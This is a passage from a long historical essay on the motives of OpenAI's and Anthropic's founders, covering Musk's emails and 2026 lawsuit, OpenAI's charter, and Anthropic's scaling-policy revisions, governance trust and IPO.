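Elon Musk's emails from the time are better evidence of how he felt. In February 2016 he told Greg Brockman, another co-founder, that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He wrote that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won, "with their one mind to rule the world philosophy". He thought DeepMind probably had a more than 10% chance of building AGI within two or three years.

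Musk feared two disasters. In one, nobody controls the AI and it kills people, perhaps because its makers didn't care enough about preventing that. In the other, the AI does what its owner wants, and the owner ends up ruling everyone else. Who owns the AI matters in the first case only because some owners are more careful than others, but in the second it is nearly all that matters. So a founder worried about accidents should be content for a careful competitor to win, while one worried about domination may not want any competitor to win, however careful.

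### AI for everyone

The founders announced OpenAI on 11 December 2015. Their statement, which Conn (2015) reprinted in *OpenAI Announced*, described a nonprofit that would put a good outcome for all above its own interest. They wanted AI to be an extension of individual human wills, "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same wording the next day. The copy now on the company's site, OpenAI (2015), omits "safely".

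The announcement mentions neither Google nor human extinction, but it is weak evidence of the founders' motives because it was meant mainly to help with hiring. Three days beforehand, Musk told Altman that the whole point of the release was to attract top talent. He had also insisted on announcing $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million, to avoid sounding hopeless compared with Google and Facebook. On launch day, the two men exchanged messages about DeepMind's plans to lure their recruits away with huge counteroffers.

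Money doesn't seem to have drawn those recruits. The first offers were for $175,000 a year plus a small share in Y Combinator's start-ups, and the founders raised the salary by $100,000 the day after the launch. Wojciech Zaremba, a founding researcher, had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook. Except perhaps for anyone who foresaw what OpenAI would become, people who wanted to be rich had better choices in 2015.

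Altman and Musk explained their theory of safety to the journalist Steven Levy. Musk thought it was probably better to have many AIs than a few. When Levy asked whether they would be empowering a Dr. Evil, Altman replied that most people are good and together contain the bad ones. He argued that many AIs would likewise stop an occasional bad actor, but that nothing could counteract a single AI vastly more powerful than everything else if it went wrong.

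Within a week, the blogger Scott Alexander published a long objection, *Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015), arguing that the founders were guarding against the lesser danger. He asked readers to imagine scientists in the 1920s who, fearing that one country would monopolise atomic bombs, invented a bomb that needed no uranium and mailed the instructions to every household. No country could monopolise this bomb, but anyone who built it slightly wrong would destroy a hemisphere, and everyone would soon be dead.

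He argued that a careful team might discover how to build a superintelligence and spend years on testing before running it. If that team had published its work, a careless team could download the design and switch it on straight away. The risk grows quickly as more groups get the design. Suppose, for illustration, that each group has a 5% chance of running it recklessly. With twenty independent groups, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

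Altman's reply to Levy implies that the other nineteen would contain the reckless one. Alexander granted that this might work if AI improves slowly and stays easy to control. But he expected something closer to a "hard takeoff", in which a system goes from animal-level to far beyond human ability in weeks, leaving the others no time to respond. He also doubted that anyone could "use" such a system, for good or evil. He would rather not have Larry Page rule the world, but he considered that far less serious than the likely destruction of the human race.

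Alexander knew that several of OpenAI's backers had read the main book on the subject, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, so he couldn't attribute their plan to ignorance. He suspected that the founders were desperate because careless teams were moving faster than anyone had expected, and that they might be gambling on openness to catch up.

In January 2016 a correspondent sent the essay to Musk, who forwarded it to the other founders, and Sutskever answered within the hour. He wrote that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI. The "Open" in OpenAI meant, he said, that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for now, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied, "Yup". Only weeks earlier, Altman had told Levy that anything the group developed would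 be available to everyone.

Sutskever answers much of Alexander's objection, but he also gives up most of the theory that wide access makes AI safe. If OpenAI stopped sharing its research as AGI approached, one organisation would control AGI and promise to share the benefits. The founders had not trusted Google to do this, so the argument for OpenAI now depended on its people being more trustworthy than Google's.

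### Who would control it

By the summer of 2017 Sutskever thought computing power would largely decide who reached AGI. He asked Musk for nearly ten times as many chips and guessed the hardware for AGI would cost less than $10 billion, which was still far more than OpenAI was raising in donations. The four leading founders, Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, discussed creating a for-profit company but fell out over who would run it.

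Musk wanted a majority of the shares and the right to appoint four directors, with three seats for the other founders. In an email that September, he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly. He expected his influence to fall to 25%, the least he was comfortable with, as the board grew to about sixteen people. In *The truth Elon left out* (2026), published while Musk was suing the company, OpenAI recalls that he also said he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars, and surprised the others by talking about his children controlling AGI.

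On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They admitted they had been careless about control because it had seemed hubristic to consider what success would mean. They wrote that Musk's terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want that, but the negotiation had convinced them that control mattered enormously to him. He insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he told them he hated the job. All of them feared that Demis Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship, so Sutskever and Brockman told Musk it made no sense to build a structure in which he could become the dictator instead.

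They had doubts about Altman too. They couldn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and his stated reasons kept changing. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation? How does it connect to your political goals?" They also accused themselves of letting the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. They hadn't pushed Musk on control because they thought their shares were good enough.

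This email is probably the best evidence of the founders' motives. The writers knew Musk and Altman well, were not trying to win a lawsuit, and admitted that their own greed had outweighed their concern. They thought Musk wanted control, and they found Altman's motives puzzling.

Musk broke off the talks nine minutes later. He said he would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to stay, because otherwise he was a fool paying for their start-up. The next morning Altman sent the group a one-line reply saying he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. He told Musk's adviser Shivon Zilis that he had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever, had found their messages inconsistent and at times childish, and needed ten days away to think.

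### Catching up with Google

Four months later Musk told his co-founders that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman's long reply that evening contains the clearest statement of concern about catastrophe in the *OpenAI Email Archives*. He wrote that OpenAI should put more effort into safety because "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that the founders were not willing to destroy the world in a close race.

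But that line in his email comes under a heading about the moral high ground, which he called "our biggest tool". He also wanted to grow from about 40 people at the beginning of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020, and to build special chips and a massive data centre. He believed that OpenAI was "uniquely" on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years. When the three years ran out in 2021, nobody had solved it, and Amodei had left to found Anthropic. Sutskever had made a similar forecast in July 2017, when he told Musk that the team would completely solve the problem of adversarial examples (inputs with small changes that fool a model) by the end of August. That problem was still unsolved years later.

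If selection favored overconfident founders, we would expect their private views to look like Brockman's. His concern seems sincere, and he had no obvious reason to fake it in a private email to Musk. But his estimate of his own team's safety work turned out to be far too high, and he used both the concern and the estimate to argue for expansion.

Musk preferred to build AGI at Tesla, which he thought was the only business that could rival Google's resources. He left OpenAI's board in February 2018. At the trial in 2026, two people described his parting remarks to the staff. According to AFP's *Musk 'was going to hit me,' OpenAI executive says at trial* (2026), Brockman recalled Musk saying that there was no purpose in the sheep dictating safety if the wolves did not. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, thought that Musk wanted to race to AGI because he feared what somebody else would do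 with it. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, Achiam said he told Musk in front of everyone that this was reckless, and Musk called him a jackass. Amodei later gave Achiam a golden trophy shaped like a jackass, with a message telling him never to stop being "a jackass for safety".

Both witnesses own large stakes in the company Musk was suing, but his own emails from that winter are consistent with their testimony. He wrote about money, talent and being a counterweight to Google, not about how to make AGI safe.

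In April 2018 OpenAI prepared a charter that tried to prevent such a race. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Someone who feared accidents more than losing would make this promise. But OpenAI kept the right to work out the details case by case, and its founders had never trusted DeepMind, the leading candidate. The charter also stated that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge, because advocacy on policy and safety would not be enough.

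### Evidence from the trial

Musk sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in 2024, claiming that they had turned a charity to which he had given $38 million into a way to make themselves rich. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. For three weeks, witnesses argued about motive, and each side's lawyers tried to show that the other side's concern for humanity was a cover for other motives.

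Brockman fared worst in the trial because he had kept a private journal. "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" he wrote in 2017, in an entry about getting "out from Elon". Fortune (2026) also quotes his view that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" "our ability to choose" and "the economics". By the time he testified, his stake was worth almost $30 billion. He had invested nothing in it, and he admitted never making a $100,000 donation he had pledged in 2015, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI co-founder under fire in Musk trial over $30 billion stake* (2026). Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman's deposition* (2026) reports that he conceded before the trial that becoming a billionaire was a secondary motivation which "definitely mattered".

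Other entries concerned honesty. After a meeting with Musk in November 2017, Brockman wrote that he couldn't say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they became a for-profit three months later "then it was a lie". He added that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to take the nonprofit from Musk and convert it without him. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, ruled before the trial that the notes "could be read to suggest" an intention to deceive. OpenAI published longer extracts and argued that they instead show Brockman explaining to himself why he mustn't make a promise he might break, and that he never made it.

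The longer extracts do make Brockman look less calculating. He was willing to stay in a nonprofit if it could raise enough money, and preferred that to joining Tesla. He also wrote of Musk that "the true answer is that we want him out". Brockman seems to have wanted to be rich, wanted Musk gone and believed in the mission, all in the same week. The journal is evidence against any account of OpenAI in which concern was the only motive that mattered after 2017. It is weaker evidence about 2015, when he was recruiting people who would have to take pay cuts.

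In more than seven hours on the stand, Musk told the court that the only way to stop AI "killing us all" was to keep it away from anyone trying to make money from it. He later acknowledged that his own AI company, xAI, was for-profit. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt didn't dispute that AGI was dangerous. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, he used hours of questions to imply that Musk worried more about safety whenever someone else was in charge. The judge had made a similar point when Musk's lawyers wanted an expert to discuss extinction, saying she found it ironic that a man so aware of the risk was building a company in the same field.

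Savitt's pattern is real, but it doesn't prove that Musk was insincere. Someone who honestly believes that he is careful and others are not will worry more when others are in charge, but so will a cynic who wants AGI for himself. Their responses to an arrangement in which nobody is in charge could distinguish them. The other founders asked for such an arrangement in 2017 and Musk walked out, which looks bad for him, though he had offered to let his control shrink over time.

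Altman argued in his defence that safe and powerful AI cost more than any charity could raise. Brockman said OpenAI had spent about $30 million on computing power in 2017 and was now spending $50 billion a year. Musk's lawyer pointed out that Stanford University had raised more than $3 billion from donors in a year, which would pay for about three weeks of OpenAI's current computing. So Altman was right that a frontier laboratory needs investors, but that doesn't settle whether the world needed OpenAI to be one. The founders originally thought it did because of Google.

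In 2019 OpenAI tried to limit the influence of money by capping investors' returns and keeping a nonprofit board in control. The cap for first-round investors was 100 times their investment. Altman told Musk in 2022 that the board could cancel all the shares if safety required it, and that he personally owned none. The limits weakened as OpenAI raised more money. In 2025 it became a public benefit corporation, still under the nonprofit's formal control but with no cap on investors' returns.

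Altman testified that the founders had started OpenAI partly because they "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person", however good that person's intentions. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports this alongside testimony that he had resisted control by others. Helen Toner, a former board member, said that the directors fired him in 2023 over concerns about his honesty and his "resistance of board oversight". Sutskever confirmed writing a memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", but he then supported Altman's return because he feared that the company would otherwise fall apart. Altman denied trying to deceive the board. He returned as chief executive within days of his dismissal, and Toner lost her board seat.

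### A verdict about dates

On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to reject Musk's case unanimously. They found that he had sued too late, so the statute of limitations barred both his claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026) reports that the jurors thought he had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021, which put his 2024 lawsuit outside the three-year limit. The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims. She said there was substantial evidence for the finding and that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot". Musk promised to appeal.

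The jurors therefore never decided whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed a charitable mission or enriched themselves unjustly. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* notes that they also had no need to consider OpenAI's argument that Musk had "unclean hands" after trying to hire its staff for a rival AI business. Because the case was decided on Musk having sued too late, the evidence about motive remains open to argument.

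### ChatGPT and the three researchers

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 for the public to test, and it had a million users within days, Fortune (2023) reported. According to Kevin Roose's *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* (*The New York Times*, 2023), OpenAI had a stronger model, GPT-4, which it planned to release early in 2023. In mid-November its staff learned that they had about two weeks to put out a chatbot based on an older model. Some executives worried that rival companies would release chatbots first. They also thought that feedback from users would help them improve GPT-4.

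The first reason is fear of a rival rather than fear of a catastrophe, because nobody thought that another company's chatbot would cause one that winter. The second is partly about safety, since developers learn about a model's faults by watching people use it. Toner said in 2024 that the board had learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. In November 2015 Altman had told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before OpenAI released anything that might compromise the safety of humanity. ChatGPT probably wasn't such a product, but directors can't judge that before a release they don't know about.

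The launch also jolted Google into the race that the founders had said they feared.

A more recent dispute concerns how OpenAI treats its safety researchers. On 9 October 2026, eight days after it ended a pause in training its most capable models, the company announced that it had fired three of them, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

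The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A laboratory has to protect secrets, some of them dangerous, and a well-meaning safety researcher can mishandle them. Without knowing what the three told METR, outsiders can't say who was right. OpenAI's position is awkward because it ruled on a dispute in which it had a stake, over information going to people whose job is to check on it.

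### Fear of AI and fear of a rival

In 2015, anyone who thought that AGI might kill everyone and that Google would be careless with it had a reason to build a competitor, and so did anyone who couldn't bear Google owning it. Of the founders' early choices, only openness distinguishes between these two fears, because it protects against a single owner but makes an accident more likely. The founders chose openness publicly. When Alexander's objection reached them, they privately agreed to abandon it later, but kept it for the time being because it helped with hiring. That suggests they worried more about domination by Google than about an accident, at least while AGI seemed distant.

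Beyond that, the founders' motives have to be considered separately. Musk's conduct in 2018 is hard to explain by a fear mainly of uncontrolled AI, since adding a second careless laboratory doesn't make the first one safer. Sutskever and Brockman applied their fear of a dictator to their own side, as few others in this history have done, and Brockman at least also worried about an accident. Altman's motives are the hardest to judge. In early 2015 he described the danger of extinction better than any of the others, but it is hard to find a later decision of his that can be explained by this fear and not by rivalry.

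By early 2023 Google was trying to catch up with OpenAI, so the reason Altman had given Musk for hurrying had lost much of its force. OpenAI still didn't slow down. By then it had other competitors to worry about. Musk had raised one as early as July 2017, when he sent Brockman and Sutskever an article about the Chinese government's ambitions in AI as perhaps another reason to change course. Brockman replied that he agreed completely, and that OpenAI should go from a nonprofit to a for-profit company and then to a government project.

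## Anthropic and the case for careful work at the frontier

Greg Brockman tried and failed to recruit Dario Amodei for OpenAI's founding team in 2015. Amodei joined OpenAI in mid-2016, rose to lead its research, and left at the end of 2020 to found Anthropic with his sister Daniela and several colleagues. They started Anthropic because they didn't trust OpenAI, just as OpenAI's founders had started their laboratory because they didn't trust Google.

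### Leaving OpenAI

The usual explanation for the departure is safety. Fortune reports that the founders left partly because they thought OpenAI cared too much about commercial products and too little about preventing harm. NDTV reports an account in which Amodei attributed the split to differences of vision and approach. In Bloomberg Originals' *The Real Reason Anthropic's CEO Walked Away From Sam Altman* (2026), he said he left because he had stopped believing that OpenAI's leaders were honest or had the motives they claimed. There had also been disagreements about safety, he said, but "that alone is not sufficient to leave", and people at Anthropic disagreed with him too.

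Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of *The Wall Street Journal* interviewed current and former employees of both companies. Their account, which To Vima republished in 2026, supports the claim that trust broke down, but it also describes a long struggle over power and credit. In 2017 Brockman suggested selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council. Amodei thought that selling it to Russia and China would be close to treason, and he considered quitting. The next year Altman promised him that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge. Amodei then learned that Altman had told those two they could fire Altman if he did a bad job.

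Other quarrels had little to do with catastrophe. Amodei didn't want Brockman working on OpenAI's language models. He was angry to learn that Altman and Brockman were meeting Barack Obama without him, and felt Altman played down his contribution. By March 2020 relations were so bad that Altman asked the executives to write reviews of one another, and the reviews started another fight. Late that year, Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay. Amodei replied that to stay, he would have to report directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman.

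Those terms concerned who reported to whom, not how OpenAI tested or released its models. They are consistent with either a desire for more power or a belief that Altman was dishonest and that no safety policy would survive under him. Someone who believed that would see the reporting line as a safety matter.

A memo from Amodei's last weeks at OpenAI is better evidence, since he wrote it before he had a company to defend. In it he distinguished "market" companies, which try to improve the world by selling products, from "public good" companies, which research safety and deal with the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He wrote that the ideal mixture was 75% public good and 25% market. Weeks later he, Daniela and nearly a dozen other employees had left OpenAI.

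### Four premises

Anthropic set out its reasoning in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), two years after its founding, and Amodei restated and extended it in his two essays on pacing the frontier. The argument has four premises: powerful AI is coming whether or not Anthropic builds it, safety research needs frontier models, a careful competitor can raise the others' standards, and commercial success pays for all this and brings influence.

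The founders based their belief that powerful AI was coming on scaling laws, which describe how models improve predictably as developers make them larger and train them on more data. Several of the founders had worked out these laws in 2019. The computing power used to train the largest models was growing tenfold a year, and training one still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope, so developers had plenty of room to keep scaling. The founders wrote that they might have preferred a transition lasting centuries, but had to prepare for the one they expected. A statement of the company's position, quoted by the forum commenter kouteiheika in 2025, calls its strategy a "calculated bet" that applies "if powerful AI is coming regardless".

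This premise would be false if the pace depended heavily on a few teams, especially the one that became Anthropic. That group had led the training of GPT-3, which the company describes as arguably the first modern large language model, so the trend that convinced them was partly a record of their own work. Others might well have followed the same path a year or two later, but a graph of rising computing power can't show how fast it would have risen without this group.

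Anthropic gave several reasons why safety research needs frontier models. Large models differ in kind from small ones and can change suddenly as they grow. The most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to criticise its own answers against written principles. And if future models turn out to be very dangerous, people will need convincing evidence of the danger, which Anthropic expected to come only from large models. This is a fuller version of Legg's 2011 argument that safety research needed a concrete understanding of AGI.

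The premise would fail if older models taught researchers nearly as much, or if researchers could study frontier models without building them. Amodei has since weakened part of it. In September 2026 he wrote that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the alignment of that year's models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, Anthropic, founded in 2021 to do safety research at the frontier, spent its early years on models too weak to teach it much about the dangers its founders feared most. It did gain experience and staff for later, and he considers the models of 2026 a gold mine for this research. He now wants every frontier company to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Where such access exists, safety researchers have less need to found a company, though that was little help to Amodei in 2020.

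Amodei calls the idea of raising other companies' standards the Race to the Top. His favourite example is recruitment. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done this, he writes, other companies become much more interested in the practice. He told Bloomberg that trustworthy companies should band together until the untrustworthy ones had little choice but to follow.

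Rivals might instead copy only what requires little sacrifice. The best evidence for the premise comes from regulation. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports that safety frameworks like the one Anthropic published in 2023 became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. The Pentagon dispute is evidence against the premise. Anthropic kept its restrictions on military use and lost its military business, while Altman announced a deal for OpenAI to do classified work. A government that wants fewer restrictions can reward whichever company drops them, and pressure from recruits did not prevent that.

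Amodei wants Anthropic to succeed commercially because he thinks a leading company has more influence on its competitors. He also told Fortune that there were "synergies" between safety and sales, because businesses value trust and reliability. Anthropic uses safety as a selling point. Hagey and Jin report that people inside the company talk about presenting it as the "healthy alternative", and that Amodei has compared OpenAI and other rivals to tobacco companies.

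This last premise would be false if money changed Anthropic more than Anthropic changed the industry. In *Anthropic*, a critical note on *Core views*, Matuschak found no discussion of incentives in the essay, although the founders, funders and employees would all face enormous pressure to accelerate. Matuschak also complained that Anthropic had not explained why other laboratories would pay attention to its safety work. Amodei has since answered the second complaint with the Race to the Top. The first is harder to answer with an argument, because it depends on how the company behaves when safety requires it to give something up.

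### The first Claude

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude, its main model, in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. By March 2023 Anthropic had begun deploying Claude, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed.

Anthropic may have given up a great deal by holding Claude back, since it might have had the first popular chatbot. The founders could not have known how popular chatbots would be, so the sacrifice would have looked smaller to them at the time. Still, a company that cared mainly about growth would have had strong reason to release its best product, and this is one of the clearest cases in which a founding team acted as the concern explanation predicts. The restraint lasted only until a rival had released a chatbot, after which releasing Claude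 would do less to speed up the field.

Some of Anthropic's critics believe it had promised not to push the frontier. They say its leaders gave early investors, employees and others the impression that it would release only second-best models. In 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it presented as an advance on the frontier, and it has kept advancing since.

Anthropic's written position in 2023 was looser than that. The company said that it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable, because it didn't want to speed up progress, and that it aimed to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier abilities. It also warned against being so cautious that the most careful researchers would only ever work on models far behind the frontier. A reader could reasonably take this, together with the decision about Claude, as a policy of never leading, though Anthropic didn't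 promise that in writing. If leaders went further in private conversations, as the critics report, then people joined or funded the company on an understanding it later dropped, and the vagueness of the public document doesn't excuse that.

Amodei generally replies that leading the field is in real tension with not accelerating it, that Anthropic has made many mistakes in handling this tension, and that the record supports the strategy overall. He says the company has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. In a profile published alongside the Bloomberg transcript, he estimates that delayed releases cost "several hundred million dollars". Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, reports that the company's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, or about $90 million a day. At that rate, the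 delays cost roughly a week's revenue, though the loss would have been a much larger share of revenue if they came when Anthropic was small.

### The promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined levels of model capability and the safeguards each would require. GovAI explains that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Neither DeepMind's founders nor OpenAI's had made such a definite promise. OpenAI's charter had offered to help a rival under conditions that OpenAI would work out case by case, whereas Anthropic had committed to restricting its own models.

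The company has revised the policy eight times. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records changes in both directions.

| Version | What became looser | What became stricter |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full testing at intervals of up to six months instead of three; signs that a model could survive and copy itself no longer trigger stronger safeguards automatically | A new threshold for AI that significantly advances AI research; written reports on capabilities and safeguards |
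| 2.1, March 2025 | No more promise to define the tests for the next safety level in advance | A new threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes |
| 2.2, May 2025 | The main security standard no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model | |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No more promise to pause whatever rivals do | Regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals |
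| 3.1, April 2026 | | A statement that Anthropic may consider pausing in cases the policy doesn't list |
| 3.2, April 2026 | | The company's independent trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Complete risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff; faster AI research counts only if progress as a whole accelerates | Anthropic must disclose when it redacts a public report |

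Version 3.3, from May 2026, mainly redrew the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons and is hard to place on either side.

Anthropic gave reasons for the earlier relaxations. For example, it stopped requiring its security standard to cover the few employees able to steal a model, because it judged that they added little to the risks in question. Some of these changes surely reflected what Anthropic had learned, since the first version was an early attempt at a new kind of rule. But Anthropic was deciding which of its own rules were unnecessary, and an outsider can't easily tell whether it relaxed a rule because it understood the risks better or because the rule was inconvenient.

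Version 3.0 changed the policy's basic logic. Anthropic writes that the old version committed it to reduce the danger of its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. It now thinks that pausing while others went ahead could leave the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic (2026) described the rewrite as a way to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more open. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, was blunter, telling *Time* (as quoted by PC Gamer) that he didn't think unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

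Anthropic has dropped its old pledge to pause, as Semafor reported, but a narrower one remains. The July 2026 version of its policy lists what Anthropic will do by itself separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to the second list. In an appendix, however, it promises to delay in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or that has helped to double the pace of AI progress.

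Anthropic promises to hold back if it has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon. It would wait until it has a strong argument that it has catastrophic risk under control, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. If all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic promises to match those measures before going on. It also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

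If a careless rival is close behind, Anthropic promises only to consider a pause. Anthropic writes that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it can't be why the company removed the old promise. The mere existence of competitors can't be the reason either, because the company already had them in 2023. The best defense of the company is that by 2026 AI was advancing much faster and governments had done little to slow it, which made pausing alone look like a bigger sacrifice, and less useful, than it had at first.

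The change also replaces a limit on risk with a comparison of risks. In the earlier arithmetic of entry, r_s stood for the risk if the founder's laboratory builds the decisive system and r_o for the risk if somebody else does. The 2023 policy in effect capped r_s. The new one allows Anthropic to go ahead with a high r_s if it believes r_o is higher. A laboratory that puts its own risk at 18% and its rivals' at 20% could therefore pass the comparison even though its risk would exceed any reasonable cap.

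A founder selected for overconfidence would misjudge that comparison because he overrates his own care relative to others. A fixed limit on danger would still restrain him if he measured the danger honestly, but a comparison with rivals gives him a reason to continue, and Amodei thinks of his rivals as something like tobacco companies. Anthropic seems to have recognized part of this problem. When a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to proceed, both the board and the independent trust must approve the risk report, and Anthropic has promised to acknowledge when it thinks a model's danger is significant in absolute terms.

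### Outsiders inside the company

The independent body is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, describes the trustees as experts in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy who have no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of shares that generally lets them choose and remove a majority of the board. On paper, Anthropic's founders gave outsiders more control than Hassabis sought at DeepMind, where he tried and failed to get three independent board seats out of nine.

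The seven co-founders also kept a majority of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. The filing provides for a single special share that carries 50.1% of these votes and is held by a firm whose only members are the co-founders. A founder can help decide how to use that share while keeping as little as 2% of the stock he or she held at the time of the sale.

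In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks like a good body for governance but not for AI safety, and that it will run the company only after enough founders have left. OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss Altman in 2023, but he was back within days. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's rules contain a route to a similar outcome.

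A decent argument for this arrangement is that founders with 50.1% of the votes can refuse outside shareholders, the group most likely to demand speed. But those votes also protect the founders if they are wrong about how careful they are. If the trustees came to think that Anthropic had become as dangerous as its rivals, they would have to prevail over the founders, the people most convinced that it hadn't.

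In September 2026 Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company as another check, and by November it had begun working with some. The evaluators are to verify that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have power because the government requires them to be there. He argues that an evaluator paid a fifth as much as the people at the next desk will eventually apply to join them, while one paid the same will depend on money from people invested in Anthropic. He thinks the evaluators are more likely to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron. He also cites another critic's complaint that Anthropic can withdraw any authority held by METR, the evaluator Amodei gives as an example.

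Karpf is probably right that evaluators do little to restrain a company that can dismiss them. They can still tell the public things it would not otherwise learn, and Amodei wants governments to require them at other frontier companies, which would partly answer Karpf's objection.

### Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to put its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general sale, citing a leap in the model's ability to hack computer systems. It gave the model to selected organisations so they could secure their software. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports METR's finding that the model could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

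Anthropic had kept a leading product from most customers for about two months, presumably losing some sales. But a wave of cyberattacks using its model would also have seriously hurt its business, so caution was partly in its own interest. The episode is fair evidence that Anthropic takes care over a specific, near danger, but weaker evidence of what it would do if a rival had a similar model ready to sell.

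Mythos Preview also bears on the charge that Anthropic pushes the frontier. A company that builds a model with dangerous new abilities puts pressure on other developers to move faster, even if it restricts the model, and it can still use the model in its own research. But Mythos Preview served one of the purposes the founders had given for a frontier laboratory. In *Core views* they had promised to look for evidence of danger and to sound the alarm if the worst scenario proved true. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that evidence had made AI's power and risks undeniable, and he called Mythos Preview perhaps the most emblematic case. Until then, he wrote, many safety advocates had asked only for measures such as transparency laws and limits on chip exports, because nothing more had seemed possible.

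### Twenty billion dollars each

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 in the largest initial public offering on record. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* that each of the seven co-founders was worth about $20 billion on paper a day later. Each had also sold about 3.4 million shares in the offering, for around $280 million. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year* that Amodei's 2025 pay was $18 million, mostly in stock.

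All seven have pledged 80% of their shares to philanthropy. At that price, each would give away about $16 billion and keep $4 billion. Amodei had outlined the pledge in a January essay in which he warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". The filing describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, with the timing and recipients still uncertain.

Amodei has already put 4.6 million of his shares in donor-advised funds, accounts that hold money for charity, according to *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He still votes those shares but no longer owns them. They were worth about $390 million after the offering and make up roughly 2% of the shares listed under his name, so almost all of his pledge is still unfulfilled.

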